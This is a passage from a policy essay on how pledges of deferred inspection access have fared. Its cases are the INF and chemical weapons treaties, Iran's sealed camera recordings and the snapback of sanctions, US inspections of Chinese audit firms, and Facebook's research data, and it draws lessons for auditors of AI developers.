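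An on-site inspection could have been useful recently. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and that Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests. Both countries deny it. Seismic sensors may miss a very small explosion or fail to tell it from other events, and inspectors on the ground could help resolve that doubt. None of the three governments can request an inspection under the treaty until they and the six other holdouts have all ratified it.

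### A timetable that needed no further decision

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, also deferred its inspections until entry into force. But entry into force required only two ratifications, which the two countries exchanged on 1 June 1988.

From then on the dates were fixed. Each side had handed over a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Thirty days after the treaty entered into force, the other side could begin "baseline" inspections to check the list, and it had to finish them within ninety days. In July and August 1988, American teams visited more than a hundred sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and Soviet teams visited about thirty in the United States and Western Europe. The treaty then allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections over thirteen years, with 20 a year for the first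 three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Numbers like these make postponement easy to see. If one side had requested all twenty inspections it was entitled to in a given year and received only twelve, the shortfall would have been clear however anyone interpreted "significant." Each side could also use its quota without accusing the other of cheating.

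This success was only partly due to good drafting. Gorbachev wanted the treaty, and each side had a reason to cooperate because it could shut out the other's inspectors if its own were shut out. An auditor can't retaliate against an AI developer in this way. Ratification could also have failed, as it did for an earlier missile treaty, SALT II. The inspections were set to end, and they stopped in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

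### A right that no state has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed ratification by any 65 countries, and it entered into force in April 1997. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed without ratifying. If the convention had required ratification by every country on a list, as the test-ban treaty does, any of the three could have blocked it by being on that list.

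The threshold also put pressure on undecided countries. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. Supporters in Washington had warned that a country outside it would have no seat on the governing council and its chemical companies would face trade restrictions. Staying out would have brought these disadvantages without stopping the other countries from going ahead.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council votes within twelve hours to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection would need at least 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, even after the treaty enters into force, so it would not go ahead if most members abstained.

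Yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused other members of hiding chemical weapons. A government that requests one may have to reveal the source of its suspicions and may provoke a challenge in return. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused country moved the evidence in time, that country can claim to have proved its innocence. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but deterrence is hard to measure, and a state that expects nobody to use the right will see almost no chance of being exposed.

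By contrast, the convention's inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared sites, and these visits imply no accusation. An access pledge that lets an auditor examine a model "on reasonable suspicion" could go unused, as the challenge inspection has, particularly if the auditor hopes for more work from the developer.

### How managed access works

Countries accepted challenge inspections partly because the convention has detailed rules, known as managed access, for protecting unrelated secrets. The inspected country may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances, so that inspectors learn nothing else about what a sample contains.

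It can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. A sample can still give them a good chance of finding a violation. If a site has 100 buildings and 5 contain traces of a weapons programme, inspectors who pick 20 at random have about a 68% chance of entering at least one of the five. The inspectors have to choose the sample, because a host who chose it could leave out all five. An auditor of an AI company could sample its training runs in the same way, provided the list of runs was complete.

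A country that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means, so secrecy is not supposed to end the inquiry. A country that won't open a locked room, for instance, might let inspectors test the air coming out of the vents.

Managed access also takes time to negotiate, so the convention sets deadlines. The inspected country must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and must grant access inside the perimeter within 108 hours. The recording starts first because the country could hide some things in four and a half days. The test-ban treaty also allows states to protect sensitive places that have nothing to do with testing, but those protections, like the inspections, cannot take effect until the treaty receives the nine ratifications it still needs.

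### What the choice of trigger does

When inspections wait for a later event, the choice of event determines who benefits from delay. North Korea could keep its past nuclear work hidden for as long as the reactors were late. A government that dislikes the test ban, if its ratification is required, can keep inspectors out of every country by not ratifying. The INF Treaty tied inspections to the calendar, so neither side could postpone them by stalling.

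Tying access to an event can still make sense. An auditor can't examine a model before it exists, and the Americans were right not to hand over reactor parts before North Korea had accounted for its plutonium. But the promise can also set a deadline. If Article IV.3 had made compliance due at the "significant portion" stage or on 1 January 2000, whichever came first, North Korea could not have used construction delays to justify waiting past that date. It might have refused to sign on those terms, but the Americans would then have learned in 1994 how little they could rely on its promise.

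## Iran's stored camera recordings and the automatic return of sanctions

Unlike Article IV.3 of North Korea's agreement, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a date that neither side could push back by working slowly. Iran was to ask its parliament to approve wider inspections after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. When the date arrived in October 2023, Iran had already stopped allowing the wider inspections, and European governments refused to lift the sanctions they were due to lift that day.

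The deal's other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. According to Erästö's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on Iran's nuclear programme*, Iran accepted temporary limits and strict monitoring, and in return the others lifted their nuclear sanctions. The main limit was on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Until 2030, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, whereas a bomb needs about 90%.

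### Provisional inspection rights

The Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to a country's ordinary safeguards agreement, lets inspectors go beyond declared sites to look for hidden ones. Iran signed it in December 2003 and followed it voluntarily until February 2006 (IAEA, 2023). Under the 2015 deal, Iran began applying it again "provisionally" on 16 January 2016, although its parliament had not ratified it.

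As late as February 2021, the IAEA reported that it had used the provisionally applied protocol to visit every location in Iran that it needed to see. But parliament had never approved the protocol, so the government could stop applying it, as it had in 2006.

Ratification was supposed to fix this. *Annex V*, the deal's timetable as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), scheduled it for "Transition Day", eight years after the deal took effect in October 2015. Even then, Iran only had to "seek" ratification, just as the United States only had to "seek" a law ending its sanctions. Iran's president could have kept Iran's promise by sending the protocol to a parliament that was certain to reject it.

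Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and a year later Iran began exceeding the deal's limits. In September 2023 France, Germany and Britain announced that they would keep their sanctions past Transition Day. They argued in a statement published by the UK government that Iran had more than 18 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium. Iran's mission to the IAEA called that decision unlawful in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), and argued that Iran had reduced its compliance only because the Americans had left and the Europeans had failed to make up for it. The protocol remained unratified. But the UN's restrictions on Iranian missiles ended on schedule, according to USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*, because they expired without anyone having to act.

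### Recordings that the inspectors could not watch

Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, after its parliament passed a law requiring the government to end all inspections beyond the ordinary safeguards agreement. Two days earlier, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had negotiated a stopgap in Tehran. The joint statement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), allowed the agency to continue its "necessary verification and monitoring activities for up to 3 months", with the details in a technical annex.

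Iran published its own explanation the next day. According to IRNA's *Iran's AEO explanation on joint statement with IAEA* (2021), the annex was confidential, the equipment would keep recording, and only Iran would hold the recordings. Iran would hand over the recordings if sanctions ended within three months; otherwise, "the information will be removed forever".

The joint statement mentions neither sanctions nor deletion. The IAEA said the arrangement was meant to let it resume full verification if Iran returned to its commitments, which is a different condition from the lifting of sanctions. Under Iran's version, the inspectors could do nothing to earn the recordings, because the most important sanctions were American and the United States was not a party to the arrangement. It was as if Larkfield, the hypothetical AI developer, had promised to show its auditor the training logs once Congress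 repealed a tax. The default also worked against the inspectors, since Iran would destroy the evidence if nobody acted for three months.

On 24 May, the day the three months ended, Iran and the IAEA agreed to store the data and keep recording for one more month, according to the agency's May 2021 update. Four days later Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the arrangement but would keep the data for up to a month. After 24 June there was no agreement. Iran did not answer Grossi's letters, and the agency had only informal indications that its equipment was still running.

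The equipment also needed servicing at least every three months, the agency's standard limit for devices that don't regularly transmit their data to Vienna. According to the IAEA's September 2021 report, that period ended on about 24 August. The agency asked for access between 21 and 29 August and did not get it. On 7 September it wrote that its confidence in maintaining "continuity of knowledge" had fallen significantly since then. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of what has happened to nuclear material or equipment since inspectors last checked it.

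By then the agency had lost part of the record. Iran had removed the agency's four cameras from a workshop in Karaj after an incident there on 23 June, possibly sabotage. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. When inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one was destroyed and another badly damaged. They recovered the storage media from three of the cameras and sealed the media without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

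A new joint statement on 12 September let inspectors service the "identified equipment" and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides. Inspectors did this from 20 to 22 September everywhere except the workshop at Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September (the IAEA's update of that day). The agency said this was contrary to the agreed terms. Iran's ambassador replied that Karaj had never been part of the agreement (Murphy, 2021, *Iran Fails to Fully Honour Agreement on Monitoring Equipment, IAEA Says*). A published list of the equipment would have settled whether Karaj was covered.

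Iran let the agency install new cameras at Karaj in December, and servicing continued every three months into 2022. On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain traces of past nuclear work, and Iran told the agency it would remove the equipment installed for the 2015 deal. That equipment included 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment and a flow meter at the heavy-water plant. About 40 cameras required by the ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

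The next day, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) said the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if it could reinstall its equipment within three to four weeks and the data stayed under seal. The equipment was not reinstalled in time, and in February 2023 the agency concluded that it could no longer re-establish continuity of knowledge. The deal was never revived, so the condition for releasing the recordings was never met.

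The same dispute then recurred. In May 2023 the agency installed cameras at workshops in Esfahan under another joint statement. When it asked for the recordings, Iran answered that it had agreed to the cameras but not to anyone collecting the data.

### What a sealed recording is worth

Inspectors could have used the recordings to count the centrifuge parts leaving a workshop and compare the total with the number Iran declared. If Iran had declared fewer than they counted, that would have suggested it was equipping a secret plant. This comparison works only if the recordings have no gaps. The workshop at Karaj had no working cameras for about six months in 2021, and the agency could not be certain that production had stopped. Suppose the workshop could make parts for 50 centrifuges a month. Iran might then have had parts for 300 uncounted centrifuges. For comparison, it was installing one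 type of centrifuge at its Natanz plant in groups of 174.

Seals cannot close such a gap, because they show whether somebody has opened a container but don't stop it from burning or going missing. Grossi also warned in September 2022 that the agency would have to establish how complete and accurate the stored data were before relying on them (The Jewish Press, 2022).

Because Iran held the only copy of the recordings, it could bargain with them whatever they showed. It wanted sanctions relief in return, so it had a reason to withhold even recordings that proved its innocence, although a country would normally gain by releasing them. Outsiders could therefore learn nothing from its refusal. The delay also made a timely warning impossible. By the time an inspector discovers in 2023 that centrifuge parts went missing in 2021, the parts may already have been in use in a tunnel for a year.

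Grossi's stopgap was still a reasonable gamble. The alternative in February 2021 was no recording at all, and indirect talks on restoring the deal began that April and seemed close to success in August 2022. Even after the loss at Karaj, the agency thought the remaining data would let it test whether Iran's declarations were consistent, provided the cameras kept running. Iran had a case too, since it had given inspectors wide access for more than two years after the Americans reimposed sanctions, and it had little else to trade. But a sealed duplicate in a third country would have kept Iran's bargaining position while removing its power to erase the record. (Digital methods can achieve something similar.)

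### How snapback works

The deal's main penalty had the opposite default. If the Security Council failed to act, sanctions on Iran came back, a mechanism that diplomats called "snapback". The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* sets out the steps:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the council's president must do so.
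3. If the council doesn't adopt that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.
4. The state that complained can stop the process before then by reporting that the problem has been solved.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Russia or China can usually protect a friendly country by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, the Council votes instead on a resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, so a veto from Britain, France or the United States is enough to bring them back by default. The US Congress later used a similar default against Chinese companies listed on American exchanges.

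The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the power to restore sanctions would expire with it. The resolution also takes note of Iran's statement that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. Iran had therefore warned that if sanctions were restored because it denied access, it would respond by denying more access.

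### August and September 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iran did not let inspectors back into the damaged plants. The agency had already lost the recordings, and now it could no longer verify the stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

France, Germany and Britain (the E3) threatened in a letter of 8 August to trigger snapback at the end of the month unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution or accepted an extension (E3, 2025). According to the news aggregator Particle News, to get an extension Iran had to give the IAEA full access, account for the uranium and negotiate seriously. The three governments sent their notification on 28 August. They could not have waited much longer, because the process takes thirty days and would have run past the expiry date if they had started it after mid-September.

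The threat of renewed sanctions led Iran to agree with the IAEA on terms for resuming inspections, in Cairo on 9 September. Iran warned that it would treat the agreement as void if the sanctions returned. The E3 did not withdraw their complaint.

On 19 September the council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. South Korea had to table it as council president, but abstained. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, and nine members voted against (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The resolution fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal for six months, until April 2026, and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

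Iran, Russia and China denied that the process was lawful. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) objected that the E3 had bypassed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Iran also argued in a letter that the E3 had no standing to trigger snapback, and accused them of chronically breaking the deal. Before the vote, Russia's representative also called the three governments "chronic violators" (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The E3 answered that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had since abandoned almost all its commitments.

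The wording favours the E3. The resolution "encourages" the parties to use the dispute procedure but does not make it a condition, and it requires only that the complaining state "believes" there has been a serious breach. The argument that the E3 lack standing is stronger, since the Europeans did keep sanctions they had promised to lift in 2023. But the resolution doesn't limit complaints to states that have kept their own commitments, and it names no court to decide the question. Even if the E3 are right, Russia and China are unlikely to enforce sanctions that they consider void.

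### What happened to the inspectors

In November 2025 the IAEA's board demanded access and information without delay, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month but had not done so for seventeen months. They had also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the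 day the 2025 bombing began. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran doesn't openly reject the obligation. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran's "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards "as soon as the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". This is the weakest kind of promise of deferred access, because it has no date and Iran decides when the conditions are right.

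Iran's reason for waiting has some merit. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. An inspection report giving the location of the surviving uranium would help anyone planning another strike. Coe and Vaynman put this trade-off between transparency and security at the centre of arms control. According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador argued at the November board meeting that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect. The Western powers replied that there was no technical obstacle to a visit. Both claims may be true, and the agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" that could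 let inspectors back without revealing everything at once.

### Whether the penalty secured access

Iran had closed the bombed sites in June 2025, before the E3 sent their complaint, so snapback did not end access to them. Snapback did help to end the Cairo agreement, though the board's resolution that November was the immediate cause, and nobody knows whether Iran would have carried the agreement out. Iran removed the cameras after the board censured it in 2022, and it barred an experienced inspector in 2023 immediately after the Europeans announced that they would keep their sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire*. These two earlier episodes show that Iran used access to retaliate, but they don't prove that pressure backfires, because governments applied it only when Iran was already obstructing inspectors.

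The threat of snapback may have worked better than its use. Iran kept applying the Additional Protocol for almost three years after the United States left the deal, even though the withdrawal gave it an obvious excuse to stop. Iran may have feared losing the remaining sanctions relief, or hoped that the next American president would rejoin. The timing supports the second explanation, because Iran set its three-month deadline a few weeks after Joe Biden took office.

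The only penalty available was the full return of six resolutions, which was too severe to use against small violations. Iran reduced access a step at a time from 2021, and the E3 were unwilling to end the deal over a missing memory card or a locked workshop. Snapback was automatic only after someone triggered it, and the E3 waited until their power to do so was about to expire.

The automatic return of sanctions was also a weaker threat than its drafters had intended, because American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most of the world's financial system by the time the E3 acted. In the keep-or-break condition, F is what the promisor still has to lose, and Iran had lost much of it in 2018, while it was complying.

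Once the sanctions were back, Iran had little to gain by relenting. Dorothy Shea, the American representative, said that their return "does not preclude later removal through diplomacy" (Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay*). But removing them now takes a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto, so Iran could readmit every inspector and still remain under sanctions.

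Suppose Larkfield forfeits 300 if it misses a deadline for letting an auditor in, and access would cost it 100. Before the deadline, it saves 200 by letting the auditor in. Once the deadline passes, the 300 is gone, and granting access would only cost it another 100. If Larkfield instead got back 200 of the 300 as soon as the auditor certified full access, it would still have a reason to comply late.

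## How US inspectors gained access to audit firms in China

Under a 2020 US law, Chinese companies faced a ban from American stock markets if US inspectors could not fully inspect their audit firms. One year of full inspections would reset the count of years towards the ban, whereas Iran could not regain its sanctions relief simply by readmitting inspectors. China had refused full audit inspections for more than a decade but allowed them in 2022, before any ban took effect.

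The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Companies listed in the United States must publish independently audited accounts, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors. Its powers extend to audit firms abroad, because foreign companies can list in the United States too. George Botic, then the board's acting chair, said in a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, that lawmakers thought exempting those firms would leave "a significant loophole".

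### What the negotiated agreements delivered

China refused access on national security grounds, according to Intelligize's *U.S. and China Finally Have an Audit Agreement, or Do They?* Audit work papers record what the auditor tested and why it accepted the company's figures. For a state-owned energy company, they might also describe its reserves or customers. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons therefore applies to audits too.

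China wanted its own officials to review the papers before the PCAOB saw them, and would allow even that only under a formal agreement. Those officials could hold some papers back, and the inspectors might never know. Other countries had similar legal requirements, but the PCAOB had worked with them through agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the board's complaint that Chinese authorities "persistently" took positions that kept the two sides from finalising or carrying out such agreements.

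In December 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator that oversees the PCAOB, brought a case against audit firms that had refused to hand over their papers on nine companies. In May 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with China's finance ministry and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), after what Shearman (2013) described as nearly two years of effort. The memorandum let the PCAOB request papers for particular investigations but did not allow cross-border inspections (*Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement*, FM magazine, 2013). It therefore left out the checks most likely to find problems that nobody knew about, because an investigation starts from a suspicion, while an inspection samples a firm's work whether or not anyone suspects it.

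PKF, an audit firm in Hong Kong, refused to testify in an investigation, partly because it thought even this narrow memorandum required the PCAOB to go through the Chinese authorities, according to a PCAOB release on Webb-site. North Korea had similarly used the Agreed Framework as a reason to refuse. The PCAOB disciplined PKF in January 2016 and a second Hong Kong firm, Crowe Horwath, in 2017. The firms had to choose between two countries' demands and had no power to change them. Conventus Law (2017) took the two cases as a sign that the memorandum had not resolved the conflict.

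### The clock in the 2020 Act

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, put pressure on the companies that used those audit firms. It works in four steps:

1. At least once a year, the PCAOB considers whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting and investigating audit firms "completely".
2. If it finds that one is, it reports this to the SEC, which publishes a list of the companies that use those firms and how many years in a row each has done so.
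3. The listed companies must disclose how much of them the government owns and whether any Chinese Communist Party officials sit on their boards.
4. After three consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in a company's shares.

The ban covers over-the-counter trading, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*, so a company could not avoid it by moving from the New York Stock Exchange to a less formal American market.

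A year of complete access resets the count of obstructed years. Under the original rule, a government could have admitted inspectors only one year in three without any company facing a ban. In December 2022 Congress cut the number of years that triggers a ban from three to two, so a government would now have to admit inspectors at least every other year to avoid one. The PCAOB can also make a new finding without waiting for its annual review.

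The PCAOB made its first findings against mainland China and Hong Kong on 16 December 2021. It named 35 audit firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, and the SEC later identified more than 170 companies. The PCAOB (2021) calculated that, in the thirteen months to September 2021, 15 firms in the two places had signed audit reports for 191 companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion. Under the three-year rule, the same finding in 2022 and 2023 would have led to a ban in 2024.

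### Eight audits in Hong Kong

China began to give way in April 2022. That month the CSRC published a draft rule that no longer required Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections of Chinese companies listed overseas, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). The CSRC also started helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three investigations the PCAOB had opened in March.

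On 26 August the PCAOB, the CSRC and the finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) on the protocol lists three criteria for complete access:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see the complete work papers and keep whatever they need.
- Inspectors can interview, and take testimony from, everyone who worked on the audits.

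The inspectors' sole right to choose what to inspect matters most, because a host that made the choice could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. The same reasoning applies when chemical weapons inspectors sample buildings.

The PCAOB called the protocol "only a first step". It had to reassess its findings by the end of the year, so it spent the autumn testing whether China would comply. It chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and didn't tell the firms or the Chinese authorities about its choice until after the signing. It then looked for the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises.

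The inspectors started with three audits at one firm and two at the other, according to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), issued that December. At each firm, they later added one audit in which it had done part of the work for another auditor. They added an eighth audit after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. These three late additions are good evidence that the inspectors chose the audits freely, because neither the firms nor officials had long to prepare for them.

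More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks and read thousands of pages. The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. To test whether documents would leave the mainland, the PCAOB asked for one batch halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and both arrived on time. China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, the South China Morning Post reported.

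The two governments' agencies described the result differently. The PCAOB said that the Chinese authorities had withheld and redacted nothing. The CSRC said that the Americans had obtained the papers through Chinese regulators, that China had taken part in the interviews, and that China had changed some personal data in the papers for information security. Both accounts may be true, because the protocol included a view-only procedure, a form of managed access, for a limited set of sensitive data. Inspectors could therefore have seen the originals of details that China changed in the copies, but neither statement settles whether they did.

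On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 findings, and the count returned to zero.

### Why the threat worked

Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair, said in *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect, Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022) that the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". Much of that leverage came from making the ban largely automatic. Once the PCAOB found in the last year of the count that it could not inspect the firms completely, the SEC had to impose the ban. No president had to decide that the inspections were worth a quarrel with China, whereas snapback began only when a government chose to trigger it. The PCAOB still had some discretion, because "completely" is a matter of judgement, and a board that wanted to avoid the ban could have accepted less access.

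The ban also came closer each year. Suppose the ban would do a government 300 units of harm, allowing access would do 100, and there is a 20% chance each year that Congress will repeal the law. While the ban is still more than a year away, the government waits, because waiting a year lowers the expected harm from access to 0.8 × 100 = 80. In the last year before the ban, it lets the inspectors in, because refusing has an expected harm of 0.8 × 300 = 240, compared with 100 for access.

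China gave way in the second of three years, though by this arithmetic a government would hold out until the last. Waiting was probably already expensive, because investors can sell before a ban. Chinese markets soared on the day in November 2022 when news came that the on-site work in Hong Kong had ended, according to The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends*. Hopes that China would ease its Covid restrictions also contributed.

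The companies at risk of delisting included the technology company Alibaba. Such companies had far more influence in Beijing than a foreign inspector or a Hong Kong audit firm, and good reason to use it, though any lobbying probably took place in private and its effect is hard to judge. The government could also remove the immediate threat completely by letting the inspectors in. The companies would then keep their listings, but could still lose them if the government obstructed inspectors again the following year.

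### Other reasons for China to agree

The timing supports Williams's explanation. More than a decade of negotiation had produced only the 2013 memorandum, but China signed the protocol 20 months after the Act became law and eight months after the first findings. Still, Williams had reason to flatter Congress, which created the PCAOB, and one case can't rule out other causes. Covid restrictions were hurting Chinese markets in 2022, so Beijing may have wanted to reassure foreign investors even without the Act.

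China may also have had less to lose by granting access. Days before the PCAOB announced the protocol, five of the country's largest state-run companies said they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China may have been withdrawing the companies whose papers it most wanted to protect before opening up the rest. In the keep-or-break condition, the Act raised F, the penalty for refusing, while the departures lowered C, the cost of access. The departures can't be the whole explanation, because the PCAOB still inspected audits of large state-owned enterprises that autumn, and the five companies might have stayed if the Act had not put them at risk.

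The threat depended on Chinese companies wanting American investors' money. If they could raise as much in Hong Kong or Shanghai, a ban would do them little harm, and the deadline could pass without China giving inspectors access to any audit files. A ban would also have hurt Americans who owned the shares, so Beijing had some reason to hope that Congress would relent.

### Whether access has lasted

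Williams warned that the December decision meant only that the PCAOB could inspect the audit firms, and was not "a clean bill of health" for them. The SEC's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022), by its chair Gary Gensler, makes the same distinction. Young's *U.S. gives failing marks to independent auditors of New York-listed Chinese companies* reported that the inspectors had found major problems in seven of the eight audits. That proportion can't be generalized to all Chinese audits, because the PCAOB had picked these eight partly for their risk and partly because China used to withhold audits like them. The PCAOB said that first inspections in other countries had turned up similar problems.

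The two firms accounted for 40% of the market among US-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. Williams said in May 2023 that inspections would cover 99% of that market by the end of the year, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2023). A firm has twelve months to correct weaknesses in its quality control. But in September 2025, during the fourth year of inspections, Botic said that the PCAOB had reported critical findings at every firm it had inspected in mainland China and Hong Kong. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* reports that the PCAOB later sanctioned a Hong Kong firm, Zhen Hui, for skipping the required quality review on all six of its audits of listed companies. Access has exposed poor audits, but it is less clear how much it has improved audit quality.

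The access has continued. In late 2025 the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no current findings of obstruction. In October 2026 the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he met the head of the CSRC and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The 2022 inspectors had done their fieldwork in Hong Kong.

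American officials are unsure whether the access is as good as it looks. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether the access was "robust". Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported that the members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

Chinese companies can also avoid the Act's countdown to delisting by changing auditors, because it counts only the years in which a company uses an auditor that the PCAOB can't fully inspect. If China shut the inspectors out again, a company with an auditor in Singapore could keep its listing, even if most of its business was in Shanghai. The more companies use auditors outside China, the less China would lose by ending the inspections. About 70 companies based in mainland China listed in the United States in the first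 nine months of 2025. Botic said that most of them used audit firms outside China and that the PCAOB would look at these audits closely.

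## Facebook's research data and Huawei's source code

The PCAOB's inspectors chose which Chinese audits to review, but academics studying Facebook could use only the data that the company prepared for them. For about two years, they didn't know that the data left out half of Facebook's American users. British inspectors read the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for years without being able to show that the same code was running in Britain's phone networks.

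### What Facebook promised in 2018

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised researchers data on how people interacted with posts and links so that they could study misinformation (Alba, 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*). The company badly needed goodwill because news had just broken that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an academic's app.

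A new organisation called Social Science One would negotiate with Facebook over the data. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit, would run the grant competition, and seven foundations would pay for it. Social Science Space's *SSRC Offers Social Media and Democracy Research Grants* (2018) explained that this arrangement was meant to keep decisions about reviews and funding independent of Facebook. Reviewers began considering proposals on 9 August 2018.

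Facebook still had a lot of control over the research. Under the terms the SSRC (2020) published, researchers could carry out only the analyses in their approved proposals and had to apply again for anything else. Social Science One and Facebook would supervise the monitoring of the researchers' code, and anyone who broke the rules faced penalties.

Researchers were also applying for data that Facebook wasn't ready to deliver. In April 2019, Facebook disclosed in *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (2019) that over the previous several months it had "begun building" a secure system for sharing the data.

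### The funders' deadline

Later in 2019 Facebook acknowledged that it would not deliver some of the promised data. It cited privacy, security and laws such as the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook receives deadline to provide researchers with data*.

The privacy worry was reasonable, especially after Cambridge Analytica. A list of the links somebody opened can identify them even without a name, if it includes their village newspaper and their employer's website. Facebook eventually used differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published counts. If 1,000 people clicked on a link, researchers might see 1,013, and they couldn't tell whether the count included any particular click.

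But the GDPR had taken effect in May 2018, before the researchers applied, so Facebook could have allowed for it. A 2020 study published by AlgorithmWatch, a European research group, concluded that the regulation need not prevent useful access, and pointed to the ways data is shared in health and environmental research.

On 27 August 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) announced that the foundations had recommended winding down the project unless Facebook delivered the originally specified data by 30 September. The SSRC immediately paused its reviews and promised to pay existing researchers their full grants whether or not the data arrived.

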